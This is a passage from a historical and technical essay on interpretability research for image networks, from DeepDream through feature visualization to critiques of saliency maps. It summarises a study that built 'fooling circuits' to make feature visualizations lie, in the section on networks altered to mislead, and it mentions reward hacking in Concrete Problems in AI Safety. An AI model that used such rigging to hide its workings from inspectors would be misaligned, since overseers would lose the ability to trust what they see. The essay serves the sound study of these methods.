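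DeepDream was a fairly crude way to study a network, because each picture mixes the responses of all the active neurons in a layer and so does not show which neuron contributed what. Mordvintsev and colleagues claimed only that it gives a qualitative sense of how abstract a layer's features are. Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) contrasted DeepDream on this point with later work, which showed what individual neurons do.

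### Dumbbells with arms

The post also included pictures of single classes, such as bananas, made from random noise. The team used essentially the method that Simonyan and colleagues had applied to ImageNet classes two years before, adding a constraint that neighbouring pixels be correlated, as they are in photographs.

One of these classes became a well-known example. When the team generated pictures of dumbbells, every picture also contained parts of a muscular arm. They suggested that the network might never have been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it, and so had failed to learn where the dumbbell stopped. (Olah later remembered the object as a barbell. ImageNet has separate classes for the two.)

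This was a real discovery about the network, and one that its accuracy would not have revealed. If nearly all the test photographs also include an arm, a classifier that partly relies on arms will do well on the test. The pictures show that adding an arm raises the score for "dumbbell", but not that the network cannot recognize a dumbbell without one, because a search for the highest possible score will include anything that helps, however little. Testing that would have meant covering the arms in real photographs, as Zeiler and Fergus had covered the faces of dogs, or showing the network dumbbells lying on the floor. The post reports no such test. It also says that visualization can help to correct mishaps of this kind, but does not describe a case in which it had.

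The post ends by listing three uses for the techniques: understanding how networks carry out difficult classification tasks, improving their design, and checking what they have learned during training. It also raises the question of whether networks could become a tool for artists and perhaps tell us something about the roots of creativity. The first three purposes are close to those of the academic vision papers, and the post does not mention risks from advanced AI. The third is useful for safety, but it is just as useful to an engineer who wants a classifier that works.

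### The public reaction

KQED's *Inside the Profoundly Creepy Dreams of Google's Neural Net* counted 2,324 comments on the post that summer. One reader saw something deeply interesting beyond the eye candy, and another asked, "Should I be scared?" Two weeks after the post, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka released the code in *DeepDream* (2015), so that anyone who could program a little could choose a layer, how many iterations to run and how far to zoom. Artists such as Memo Akten and Gene Kogan started using it immediately, according to Google's *Exploring the Intersection of Art and Machine Intelligence* (2016). Mordvintsev told Bailey that many people had gone into machine learning and computer vision because of DeepDream, some of them to do PhDs based on it.

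Olah was less sure that the attention had helped. In a 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, he said that people were very excited for a month or two, but the team did not yet understand its results well enough to turn the excitement into progress. He compared DeepDream to an early stage in the invention of the microscope, when somebody noticed that a distorted piece of glass made parts of things look larger. He also recalled never following up on emails from psychologists who wanted to investigate the resemblance to psychedelic experiences.

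### Chris Olah's route to Google Brain

Olah came to neural networks from 3D printing. He had left university in Canada to help an acquaintance who was tried and eventually acquitted over chemicals that police had mistaken for bomb-making materials. In 2012 he won a Thiel Fellowship, which gave $100,000 to people under 20 to pursue their own projects. He used it to work on 3D printers and free design software for them, hoping that cheap printers might one day end scarcity.

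After about a year Olah switched to machine learning. His main collaborator on the 3D printing project dropped out around then. The physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Olah knew in Toronto, was writing a textbook on neural networks and tried out the material in a series of seminars. This was soon after AlexNet's victory, when interest in neural networks was about to grow quickly. Olah says that Nielsen treated him much like a graduate student for six months or a year.

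The earliest connection to people who later became important in AI safety dates from the same period. Olah was friends with Dario Amodei, then a graduate student, who gave so much of his stipend to the charity evaluator GiveWell that he got to know Holden Karnofsky, one of its founders. In 2012 or 2013 the three had dinner, and Olah explained his plans for 3D printing. Karnofsky said the project did not seem valuable but was a good way to develop skills. Olah was "miffed", but later thought the criticism had been useful.

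Olah said the dinner contributed "a little bit" to his decision to leave 3D printing. One probably can't claim more for it than that, even though Amodei later co-founded Anthropic with Olah and others, and Karnofsky went on to lead Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety. When the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked whether Karnofsky had recommended machine learning, Olah answered, "No, not at all," and said he was already excited about it for other reasons. This denial is fairly credible, since 80,000 Hours' listeners would have enjoyed the opposite answer. Karnofsky was also not an obvious recruiter for AI safety at the time, as he had publicly argued against donating to the Singularity Institute in May 2012.

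Olah then wrote to research groups asking to visit, sometimes spending a week on a single email. Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the Montreal work on activation maximization, accepted him as a PhD student, but Olah did not go. After he gave a talk at Google, Jeff Dean, a co-founder of Google Brain, took him on for an internship that lasted two years. Google Brain then had about 30 people. Olah worked a little on generative models and TensorFlow, but spent most of his time trying to find out what was going on inside neural networks. He recalled that very few others were thinking about this, and named two, Matthew Zeiler and Mordvintsev, who both came from computer vision.

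### The attempts that failed

Olah told 80,000 Hours in his other interview that year that one of his early attempts to understand networks was topological. None of those early attempts used saliency maps or single neurons. Topology studies the properties of shapes that survive stretching and bending, and a layer of a network can be seen as stretching and bending the space in which its inputs lie. Suppose the points of one class form a disc and those of another form a ring around it. No straight line can separate the disc from the ring, however the plane is stretched and bent, unless it is torn or folded over. If a layer adds a third dimension, it can lift the disc above the ring so that a flat surface between them separates the two classes.

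This partly explains why the number of neurons in a layer matters. But the reasoning depends on knowing the shape of the data, and nobody knows what shape photographs of school buses, for example, form in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Olah said the approach does not scale beyond the most trivial systems.

Olah also tried dimensionality reduction. A layer of 500 neurons turns each input into a list of 500 numbers, and dimensionality reduction places the inputs on a flat map so that those with similar lists lie close together. Such a map might show that a network represents two breeds of dog in nearly the same way, but not which neurons and weights are responsible. Reducing 500 dimensions to two also always loses information. He said this method did not work very well either, "at least for me".

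When Mordvintsev gave a talk at Google about the early DeepDream results, Olah dropped every other project to join in. He remembers, among other things, trying different layers and applying the technique to individual classes, which led to the pictures with arms. The approach that eventually became the circuits work grew out of this experiment, which Mordvintsev, a vision engineer, had begun in his spare time. Olah joined it after his own ideas had failed, not as part of a plan to make AI safe.

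### Safety and curiosity

In the first of these interviews, in 2021, Olah said he cares about how neural networks work "for safety reasons" and also because it is a crazy thing about the world "that I just want to understand". He was describing his motives at that time. When he described what had attracted him to the subject as a teenager, he talked only about the puzzle of what goes on inside these systems.

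Olah told 80,000 Hours that the safety reason was partly that a system might do the right thing for the wrong reasons. It might behave well in every test while relying on an unnoticed bias, or while trying to get rewards from people rather than to help them. The dumbbells are a harmless case of the same problem, in which a network gives correct answers by using something other than what its makers intended. However, in 2015 Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka described the dumbbells as a training mishap and did not draw any lesson from them about more powerful systems.

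Olah tried to have a few conversations about effective altruism at Google Brain, and thinks that his colleagues "were just confused by me". This suggests that he already took the movement's ideas seriously while working there, and that they were unfamiliar to most of the group. Whatever Olah's own motives were, a shared worry about AI risk among the staff was not why Google Brain funded visualization research.

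### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

The first document to connect Olah publicly with AI safety appeared a year after DeepDream. Its six authors were Amodei, who had joined Google Brain by then, Olah and Dan Mané, also of Google Brain, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Paul Christiano of Berkeley and John Schulman of OpenAI. Amodei and Olah are marked as equal contributors. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, define an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from a machine-learning system because of poor design. They illustrate five research problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

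- Avoiding negative side effects: the robot should not knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Avoiding reward hacking: a robot that earns rewards for not seeing any mess should not simply switch off its vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away sweet wrappers but not lost telephones, although nobody has time to check every decision.
- Safe exploration: it may experiment with ways of mopping, but should not put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
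- Robustness to distributional shift: what it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory, and it should recognise when it is in an unfamiliar situation.

Interpretability appears near the end, outside the five problems, in a list of related problems that other researchers were studying, along with privacy, fairness, security, abuse and policy. The entry, called "Transparency", consists of one question, "How can we understand what complicated ML systems are doing?", and four references, all on visualization: a 2015 essay by Olah on visualizing representations, *Inceptionism*, the work of Yosinski and colleagues, and a 2016 paper by Anh Nguyen and others on generating preferred inputs for neurons. Amodei and colleagues expected fruitful intersections between such topics and their own, but did not describe any for transparency.

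*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* discusses systems that fail silently in its section on distributional shift, where a classifier that had only seen dumbbells with arms would have been a good illustration. The section proposes statistical methods, such as estimating a system's error rate on new data without labels. None of the experiments suggested for the paper's five problems involves looking inside a trained network. The closest idea is a "reward autoencoder", which would encourage a robot to act so that an observer could easily infer its goal, but this concerns the robot's behaviour rather than its neurons. Olah's (2016) announcement of the paper on Google's research blog, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, does not mention interpretability.

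The omission is striking because one of the two lead authors spent most of his time on interpretability. The reason may be that the paper concentrates on agents that learn by trial and error, whereas the visual methods of the time worked on image classifiers. Olah may also have thought that interpretability would help with safety but not yet had an argument good enough to publish. Amodei's view is much stronger now. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, which he wrote long after he and Olah had left Google, argues that ruling out deception and power-seeking in AI systems will require seeing inside them much more clearly.

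The paper is also cautious in discussing advanced AI. Amodei and colleagues write that accidents can be discussed productively without invoking extreme scenarios about superintelligence, which can lead to imprecise speculation. They describe the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as part of a "futurist community" and contrast those groups' work with their own focus on experiments. Still, they think it prudent to develop an approach to safety that will remain relevant as autonomous systems become more powerful. In his announcement, Olah calls the five problems minor today but important for future systems. By their own account, Amodei and colleagues were motivated by safety and wrote the paper to persuade machine-learning researchers who distrusted the subject.

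### How much the personal ties explain

By 2016 the ties were close. In a post with the same title as the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that four of the paper's authors were friends and technical advisors of Open Philanthropy, and recommended the paper as an example of the research he would be most excited to fund. The paper thanks Karnofsky and Dean for discussions, and the Google Brain team for a supportive environment and for encouraging publication. Christiano had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology.

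Given these connections, Olah probably knew the arguments about AI risk well before 2016, perhaps before he arrived at Google. But the connections are weak evidence about why he studied image networks. Mordvintsev began the DeepDream work with no known connection to the safety community, and Yosinski and colleagues were doing similar research at the same time for ordinary scientific reasons. The work on optimising images at Google in 2015 can therefore be explained without a safety motive.

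Olah's interest in safety might help explain why he continued. He recalled that Zeiler, the one early researcher he named besides Mordvintsev, did a little work of this kind and then "sort of stopped". By his own account, Olah believed that understanding neural networks would one day matter for safety, which gave him an additional reason to keep going through years of failed attempts. But he was also, by that same account, obsessed with the puzzle, and an obsessed person would have kept going without the safety motive.

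## Feature visualization and its tests, 2017 to 2024

A DeepDream picture mixes the responses of a whole layer, so it cannot show what any one neuron detects. Two of DeepDream's three creators, Olah and Mordvintsev, worked with Schubert on a method that could show this, and published it in *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill. They collected the known ways of getting clear pictures of single neurons, added some of their own and published a picture for every channel of InceptionV1. They gave only a general reason for the work, a growing sense that people need to be able to interpret neural networks. Researchers studying InceptionV1 came to rely on such pictures, and from 2020 a group of vision scientists in Tübingen tested how much the pictures help people understand the network.

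### What to maximize

The method starts with a choice of what number the search should increase.

| Target | Quantity to maximize | Resulting picture |
|---|---|---|
| One position in a channel | The activation there | The pattern that the filter detects, once |
| A whole channel | The average activation over all positions | The same pattern all over the image |
| A whole layer | The sum of the squared activations | DeepDream |
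| A class | The class score | Parts of the object, often several times |

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert mostly visualised whole channels. For classes, they preferred the raw score to the probability, as Simonyan and colleagues had. They suggested another possible reason why the probability gives worse pictures, which is that it may be harder to optimise through the last step of the network.

Searching ImageNet for the photographs that activate a channel most is much easier than optimising an image, but things occur together in photographs. If a channel's top photographs all show dogs' faces, the channel may respond to the whole face or only to the eyes. An optimised image should contain only what raises the activation, and so separate the causes of a response from things that merely accompany them. Later critics tested this claim in particular.

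### Why the pictures turn into noise

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert thought the noise and fine repetitive patterns that plain gradient ascent produces were closely related to adversarial examples, which are images with tiny alterations that make a classifier misclassify them.

Yosinski and colleagues had attributed the patterns to the large weights on fine filters. The 2017 article adds another cause, in the network's design. A filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7, so pixels 3 and 5 fall under two positions and pixel 4 under only one. Backpropagation adds up the contributions from all positions, so the gradient alternates between strong and weak from one pixel to the next. Pooling makes this worse because it passes the whole signal to the largest number in each neighbourhood and nothing to the others. The three researchers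 called this an important part of the explanation but said they did not fully understand the patterns.

Academic groups had already found several ways to suppress the noise. Mahendran and Vedaldi used a smoothness penalty, and Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune used blurring. Both methods suppress high frequencies, meaning patterns that change over a few pixels, so they also weaken real edges. In 2016, Mike Tyka, one of DeepDream's creators, reduced this damage with a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves edges.

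Another remedy, from the DeepDream work, is to shift the image by a small random number of pixels before each step. This disrupts noise patterns, which work only if they line up exactly with the positions of the filters, but a dog's ear is still recognizable two pixels further left. The 2017 recipe shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels at each of its 2,560 steps.

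Nguyen, Yosinski, Clune and others had also tried a much stronger constraint. They took a second network trained to generate realistic images, and searched for the input to that network whose output most activated the chosen neuron. This gives the most photographic results, but makes it hard to tell which parts of a picture come from the classifier and which from the generator. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert did not use a generator for this reason, and accepted stranger pictures.

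### Optimising waves instead of pixels

By their own account, the article's largest technical contribution was probably preconditioning, which changes how the search moves through the space of images. One can describe any image as a sum of waves, from broad shading to stripes a pixel wide. In photographs the broad waves are much stronger, with a typical size roughly proportional to 1/f, where f is the frequency. The program therefore stores a list z with one number per wave, and builds the image x by scaling each wave to its typical size and adding them up:

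x = A z

Here A stands for the scaling and adding. Gradient ascent on z then changes the image by

Δx = η A Aᵀ g

where g is the ordinary gradient with respect to the pixels and η is the step size. Since A appears twice, each part of the gradient shrinks by a factor of 1/f². Suppose the gradient has strength 1 at frequency 1 and strength 10 at frequency 10. In pixel space the fine pattern grows ten times as fast as the broad one. In the new space their speeds are 1 and 10/100 = 0.1, so the broad pattern grows ten times as fast as the fine one. The program treats colour similarly, using the correlations between red, green and blue in the training photographs.

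Unlike a penalty, preconditioning leaves the best possible image unchanged, and fine detail can still form if the gradient consistently favors it. But the search has many local peaks, and changing the space affects which one it climbs. The researchers could not tell whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or also steers it towards more natural pictures. The ordinary search kept improving with exponentially more steps, which suggests that it is merely slow. Yet preconditioning reduced the fine patterns even without any other remedy.

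The idea grew out of practical experiments. Audun Øygard blurred the gradient in 2015, and in 2016 Mordvintsev found that equalising the gradient's frequencies greatly improved the pictures. Olah then recognised that this was ordinary gradient ascent in different coordinates, and he and Mordvintsev worked out the details together.

### Several pictures for one neuron

A single good picture may mislead about what a channel detects. For a channel in the middle of the network, the search produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. When the team generated several different pictures for the same channel, some had no eyes, but all had the texture of fur. The photographs that activated the channel broadly confirmed that it responded to this texture, and one showed a spoon whose texture and colour resembled a dog's coat.

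Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had looked for such variety by starting the search from different photographs, which by the 2017 article's account had only limited success. Donglai Wei and colleagues had grouped the training images by their activations and made one picture per group. Mordvintsev's solution was to optimise several images at once and penalise their similarity. For each image the program calculates

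G(i, j) = Σ aᵢ aⱼ, summed over all positions

which records how strongly channels i and j respond in the same places. It then subtracts the cosine similarity between the G tables of every pair of images from the objective. G ignores where things are, so merely moving the fur to another corner does not count as variety.

This table comes from style transfer, a technique that Leon Gatys, Alexander Ecker and Matthias Bethge published in 2015 for repainting a photograph in an artist's style. Bethge, a vision scientist at Tübingen, later helped lead two of the studies that tested feature visualization. Pushing the images to differ sometimes added irrelevant details such as stray eyes, but it also showed that one channel was polysemantic, responding to cats, foxes and cars.

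Most of the constraints on the image came from academic vision research, while the random shifts, preconditioning and diversity term came from Google, largely from Mordvintsev.

### From pictures to explanations of a decision

A picture of what a channel detects does not show whether the channel mattered for a given answer. Saliency maps address that question, but in terms of pixels. Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, which Olah published with six co-authors in March 2018, combined the two approaches. For a chosen photograph, it replaced the numbers of the active channels with their feature visualizations, so that a reader sees a small picture of a floppy ear instead of "channel 447 has activation 3.2". The team called this a semantic dictionary.

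Pictures can show differences between features that a verbal label would hide. For example, InceptionV1 has several detectors that could all be labeled "ear", but they respond to floppy ears with different degrees of droop, lengths and surroundings.

The team then estimated each channel's effect on a class score by multiplying its activation by the slope of the score with respect to that activation. In the four-pixel classifier used earlier, the neurons have activations P = 4, Q = 0 and R = 3, and the score is 3P + 2Q − R = 9. The slopes are 3, 2 and −1, so Q looks important by slope alone, even though it is off. Multiplying by the activations gives 12, 0 and −3, which add up to the score of 9. The method is exact here because the score is a weighted sum of the activations. It becomes an approximation when there are more layers between the neurons and the score.

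In a photograph of a Labrador retriever, the method showed where the network had detected a floppy ear and how much this raised the score for "Labrador retriever". The same calculation works between two hidden layers, so a user could click on a channel and find the earlier channels that contributed most to it. This comes fairly close to tracing a circuit, but only for a single photograph.

No one can read hundreds of channels at hundreds of positions, so the team used non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates the table of activations with a few groups. Each group consists of a map of positions and a list of channels that tend to be active there, with all entries zero or positive. The groups must be computed separately for each photograph.

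Alongside the article, Google released Lucid, a free software library, and notebooks that ran the examples with one click. Other researchers could now make such pictures without expertise in optimisation, which probably helped the method spread as much as any of its technical merits did.

Olah and his coauthors devoted a section to whether people should trust these displays. They conceded that recent work had found many attribution methods unreliable, but argued that attribution between adjacent layers is reliable because the relationship between them is essentially linear. They said they used InceptionV1 because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, for reasons they had not yet found. That was a sensible choice for a demonstration, but it makes success on InceptionV1 weak evidence about other networks.

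### Activation atlases

These displays still concern one photograph at a time. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, made a map of a whole layer. Shan Carter did most of the experiments and writing, and Carter's announcement on Google's research blog presented the work as a collaboration with OpenAI, where Olah now worked. They built an atlas as follows:

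1. Run one million ImageNet photographs through the network and record, for each, all the channels of a layer at one random position. Each record is a list of perhaps 512 numbers.
2. Use a dimensionality reduction program, UMAP, to place the million lists on a flat map.
3. Draw a grid over the map and average the lists in each cell.
4. Make a feature visualization for each average, and label it with the class that it supports most.

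The fourth step needed a new objective. Let v be the average list in a cell and h the activations that an image produces. The team maximized the dot product h·v multiplied by a power of the cosine of the angle between h and v. They added the cosine because a search can make the dot product large by driving one channel very high, regardless of the rest. If v is (1, 1), an image with activations (10, 0) has a dot product of 10, while an image with activations (4, 4) has the right proportions but a dot product of only 8. Multiplying by the first power of the cosine changes these scores to 7.1 and 8.

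Carter and colleagues compared neurons to letters and the averages to words, since common words are a better guide than the alphabet to what people write about. The map of a middle layer has regions for animal heads, fur, legs on various kinds of ground, beaches, printed text, people and fruit. An atlas of the activations that support "fireboat" shows windows, cranes and water. The windows alone support "streetcar" more strongly than "fireboat".

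The most useful result came from comparing two similar classes, "great white shark" and "grey whale". One cell that distinguished the shark from the whale resembled both the red stitching on a baseball and a shark's white teeth and pink mouth, and it also supported the class "baseball". The team therefore pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the classifier's first choice changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it changed to "baseball". Using the same method, the team found that the network used its steam locomotive detectors to recognise scuba divers' air tanks.

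They then tried ten such patches, each on 1,000 training photographs. The patches changed the answer to the intended wrong class about 40% of the time, and about half the time when the program could choose the best corner and size. They also compared these patches with random noise patches to check that the effect did not come merely from covering up the animal.

This is better evidence than anything in the two earlier articles, because people looked at the pictures, predicted an error that nobody knew about and then produced it. However, they chose the comparisons that looked promising, and they say that many others reveal nothing similar. A systematic search for harmful patches would also have worked far more reliably. The map depends on UMAP's settings and the grid size, and the team rejected other ways of grouping the activations partly because the resulting pictures looked less interpretable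 to them.

### Do the pictures help people?

In 2020, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues ran the first controlled test of whether people can use feature visualizations to predict activations inside the network, published as *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. The group worked in Tübingen with mostly German public funding, and cited the spread of deep learning and the European Union's "right to explanation" as reasons for the study.

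Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1 and nine that activated it weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs also activated it strongly. One photograph came from the top of the channel's activation range and the other from the bottom, which made the task about as easy as possible.

The ten participants in the main experiment chose correctly 82% of the time with feature visualizations and 92% of the time with ordinary ImageNet photographs, which the researchers had intended as a simple baseline. Guessing would give 50%. Participants were also more confident with photographs, and their correct answers were 3.7 seconds faster on average.

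A second experiment with 23 people found no significant difference between experts and laypeople. With a single reference image, accuracy fell to about 65% for visualizations and 73% for photographs. It made little difference whether the channels were random or were ones that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had picked out as especially interpretable. This last result is evidence against the suspicion that the published pictures were merely the best ones.

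The task favours photographs, so its results do not show that feature visualization is a waste of effort. Participants had to match photographs with photographs, and anything that usually accompanies a feature helps with that. If a channel responds to dogs' eyes, a participant who wrongly believes that it responds to whole dogs will still answer correctly nearly every time. Borowski and colleagues replied that the purpose of these methods is to explain how a network handles natural images. That is fair, but their task could not detect the advantage claimed in 2017, that optimisation separates what causes a response from what merely appears alongside the cause.

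Reviewers and audiences raised similar points, so the group designed another experiment. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a 90 × 90 pixel square covered. They placed one square where it lowered the activation most and the other where it lowered it least. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the channel strongly. Someone who knows that a channel responds to eyes should choose the copy in which the eyes are visible.

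The researchers recruited 323 people online and also took the test themselves. Participants who saw no reference images were right 60% of the time, because people can often guess that the main object matters. Feature visualizations raised this to 68%. Photographs, a mixture of both, and photographs blurred except for the most important patch all gave 66% or 67%. The differences between the kinds of reference image were not significant. Simply choosing the copy with the main object uncovered gave 63%. The two lead researchers, who had designed the task, did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the online participants.

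This test addresses the right claim, and the result counts against it. If optimised images isolated causes as well as the 2017 article suggested, people should have done clearly better with them than with photographs. But the squares have a fixed size and often cover several things at once, and in some trials the two copies had nearly the same activation. People did better when the activations differed more, and for most channels they were close to chance whichever type of image they saw. A more precise intervention might reveal an advantage that this one missed. The finding is therefore best read as a failure to confirm the claim, under conditions in which a large effect would probably have shown up.

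### Networks altered to mislead

Some of the same researchers, joined by colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, then asked whether someone could fake feature visualizations. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks that classify photographs normally but produce false visualizations.

Their "fooling circuit" relies on a small extra classifier, E, which outputs 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for an image made by optimisation. Telling the two apart is easy, since an optimised image starts as noise and never comes to resemble a photograph. Let F be the network's detector for feathers and D its detector for doughnuts. One can write the circuit as

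B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

where k is a large number, say 100. On a photograph of feathers with F = 7 and D = 2, E is 1, so B = max(0, 2 − 100) = 0, C = 7 and A = 7. The new unit A behaves exactly like the feather detector. During feature visualization E is 0, so C is off and A equals D. The search therefore maximizes D and draws a doughnut.

Geirhos and colleagues fitted such circuits to every class in InceptionV1, so that visualising one class produced the picture for another. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make its units display the Mona Lisa. Their second method needed no classifier. Optimised images usually activate a unit far more than any photograph does, so they added units that stay inactive until the activation exceeds the range that photographs produce. This gave all 512 units in a layer of another network, ResNet-50,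 nearly the same picture, and the accuracy did not change.

These are existence proofs, and nobody suspects that training produces such circuits by itself. They matter if a regulator uses feature visualization to inspect a company's model, because the company could rig the result.

The researchers also tested an ordinary InceptionV1. They reasoned that if a visualization of "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats do. They measured the similarity at each layer, on a scale where 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes and 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class. The value was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. They concluded that feature visualizations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

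That conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. Class visualizations show repeated parts of objects in odd colours, so we would expect the early layers to respond differently. The low similarity in the middle layers, which detect textures and parts of objects, is more troubling. But the test covers only class visualizations, while the circuits work relies mostly on visualizations of hidden channels, which might give a different result.

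Finally, Geirhos and colleagues proved that knowing where a function is largest and smallest does not in general allow anyone to predict its other values. Two functions of two pixels, each with brightness between 0 and 1, show why:

f = 0.99x₁ + 0.01x₂

g = 0.01x₁ + 0.99x₂

The functions f and g are both largest when both pixels are white and smallest when both are black, so they have identical visualizations. Yet on an image with only the first pixel white, f is 0.99 and g is 0.01. The theorems extend this to neural networks in general, and show that a user who sees only the extremes cannot be sure of predicting other values better than by guessing the midpoint. These results rule out a guarantee in the worst case, but a method can be useful without one. The paper recommends using feature visualization to form hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always combining it with other evidence.

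This paper shows signs that vision science and AI safety were mixing. It opens with the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. Wieland Brendel, one of its senior authors, acknowledged funding from Open Philanthropy as well as from German agencies, and the team thanked Olah for feedback.

### Pictures as variable names

In February 2023, some months before *Don't trust your eyes* appeared, Olah had described a more modest role for the pictures in a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. Apparently replying to an audience member who questioned them, he said that a visualization is not decisive evidence about a neuron and is "more like a variable name that we can put there" (Olah, 2023). Few people know what "4C447" refers to, so a suggestive picture is easier to work with. The explanation itself, he added, lies in the weights, such as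 those that connect the car detector to its window and wheel detectors. One can check those detectors by their own weights, if necessary all the way back to the pixels.

This is a good answer to the theorems. The functions f and g have the same extremes, but anyone who reads their weights can tell them apart at once. It also deals with much of the fooling circuit, because an inspector can find E, B and C in the network. And a label can be useful without being the best possible predictor of activations.

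It is a weaker response to the experiments. If the pictures only serve as names, the top nine photographs would work at least as well, and they are easier to obtain. Olah also said in the same talk that the visualizations provide "certain kinds of causal evidence", the claim that Zimmermann and colleagues had tested and failed to confirm.

A wrong name for a neuron can also mislead researchers when nobody has traced the whole network. The weights show that one neuron excites another, but not that the first detects windows. For that, a researcher must either trust the neuron's name or trace the weights back through every earlier layer, which Olah acknowledged is a lot of work. In practice, people trace a few neurons this way and rely on feature visualizations for the rest. Olah rightly said that anyone who wants to be confident about a neuron should study it in several other ways, but most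 of a network is still understood through names that nobody has checked.

### Later attempts to make the pictures reliable

The problem is harder in newer networks. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) found in *VITAL* that the standard 2017 method produces highly repetitive patterns on ResNet-50 and on vision transformers, a more recent design. This supports the worry that InceptionV1 was an unusually favourable case.

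Their remedy is to search for an image whose activations have the same distribution of values as those of real photographs that activate the neuron, rather than an image that maximizes the activation. Suppose a channel has activations 3, 0 and 9 at three positions in the artificial image, and 5, 1 and 2 in a photograph. The program matches them by rank, so it moves the 9 towards 5, the 3 towards 2 and the 0 towards 1. An image covered in dogs' eyes would have high values everywhere, so it would fit badly.

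Görgün and colleagues report that people found the results easier to understand. But the approach reintroduces a reliance on photographs, which also contain things that merely accompany a feature. For example, photographs that activate a beak channel may also contain grass. The method tries to remove this extra content by weighting each activation by its estimated relevance to the neuron, so the images are only as reliable as that estimate. Because the search directly targets natural activations, the images would probably also do well on the similarity test of Geirhos and colleagues, but a good result would mean less than it would for other methods.

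A more theoretical proposal finds fault with photographs too. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that very strong activations are rare, so a collection of photographs above some cut-off consists largely of ones that barely passed it. A slight change in the cut-off can replace many of them and seem to change the feature's meaning. They would rather make strongly activating images gradually more likely:

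q(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x)) / Z

Here p(x) is how common an image is among natural ones, s(x) is the activation, β sets how strongly the formula favors high activations, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 1, the formula multiplies the probability of an image with activation 2, relative to one with activation 0, by about 7.4. They prove that, of all distributions with a given average activation, this one is the closest to the distribution of natural images. In a two-dimensional toy example with an average activation of 7, its distance from the natural distribution was 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.62 for a cut-off.

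The team needed a model of natural images to draw images from q, and used a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. They tested the method on DINOv3, a recent vision model. The old objection to generators still applies, because a diffusion model has learned that dog ears usually appear with the rest of the dog. If a picture for an ear detector shows a whole dog, the dog may have come from the diffusion model rather than from DINOv3.

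## Doubts about saliency maps and single neurons in academic research, 2017 to 2020

While Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert were making clearer pictures of neurons, other researchers began testing interpretability methods without relying on how convincing the pictures looked. They disagreed about whether saliency maps show what a network has learned and whether single neurons mean anything. Much of the criticism of saliency maps came from Google Brain, where Olah worked when the criticism began.

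### Identical networks, different maps

By 2017 there were many alternatives to the original saliency map, which shows the slope of the class score with respect to each pixel. One, "gradient × input", multiplies each slope by the pixel's brightness. Another, integrated gradients, gradually changes a baseline image, often a black one, into the photograph. It averages each pixel's slope along the way and multiplies that average by the pixel's difference from the baseline.

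Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested such methods on two networks that compute the same thing. They trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white). For the second network they subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the first layer's biases to compensate:

b₂ = b₁ − w·m

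Here w is a neuron's list of weights and m is the shift, in this case −1 for every pixel. All later layers receive the same numbers as before, so the two networks always produce the same output. Kindermans and colleagues argued that the two networks' saliency maps should therefore be the same too.

For example, a neuron with one input pixel, a weight of 2 and a bias of 0 gives a total of 2 for a white pixel with brightness 1. After the shift, the white pixel has brightness 0 and the bias is 2, so the total is still 2. The slope also stays at 2. But gradient × input gives the white pixel 2 before the shift and 0 after it, and gives a black pixel 0 before and −2 after. The map now highlights the background instead of the digit, although the network's behaviour is unchanged.

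Plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed this test, and gradient × input failed. Integrated gradients passed with the darkest possible image as its baseline but failed with an image of zeros. When the team added a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant, integrated gradients failed with both baselines. They also used a hand-drawn cat to create a shift that would produce a misleading map of their choosing.

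One defense of integrated gradients is that an explanation always involves a comparison, so a different baseline should give a different answer. This seems right, but a finished map does not show which baseline was used, and people who use these maps may never have thought about it.

Five of the eight researchers were at Google Brain and three at the Technical University of Berlin. The Google Brain researchers included Dumitru Erhan, who had led the Montreal work on activation maximization. All eight wanted explanations that would build users' trust, identify failures and make it easier to use neural networks in health care, security and transport.

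### Destroying what the network learned

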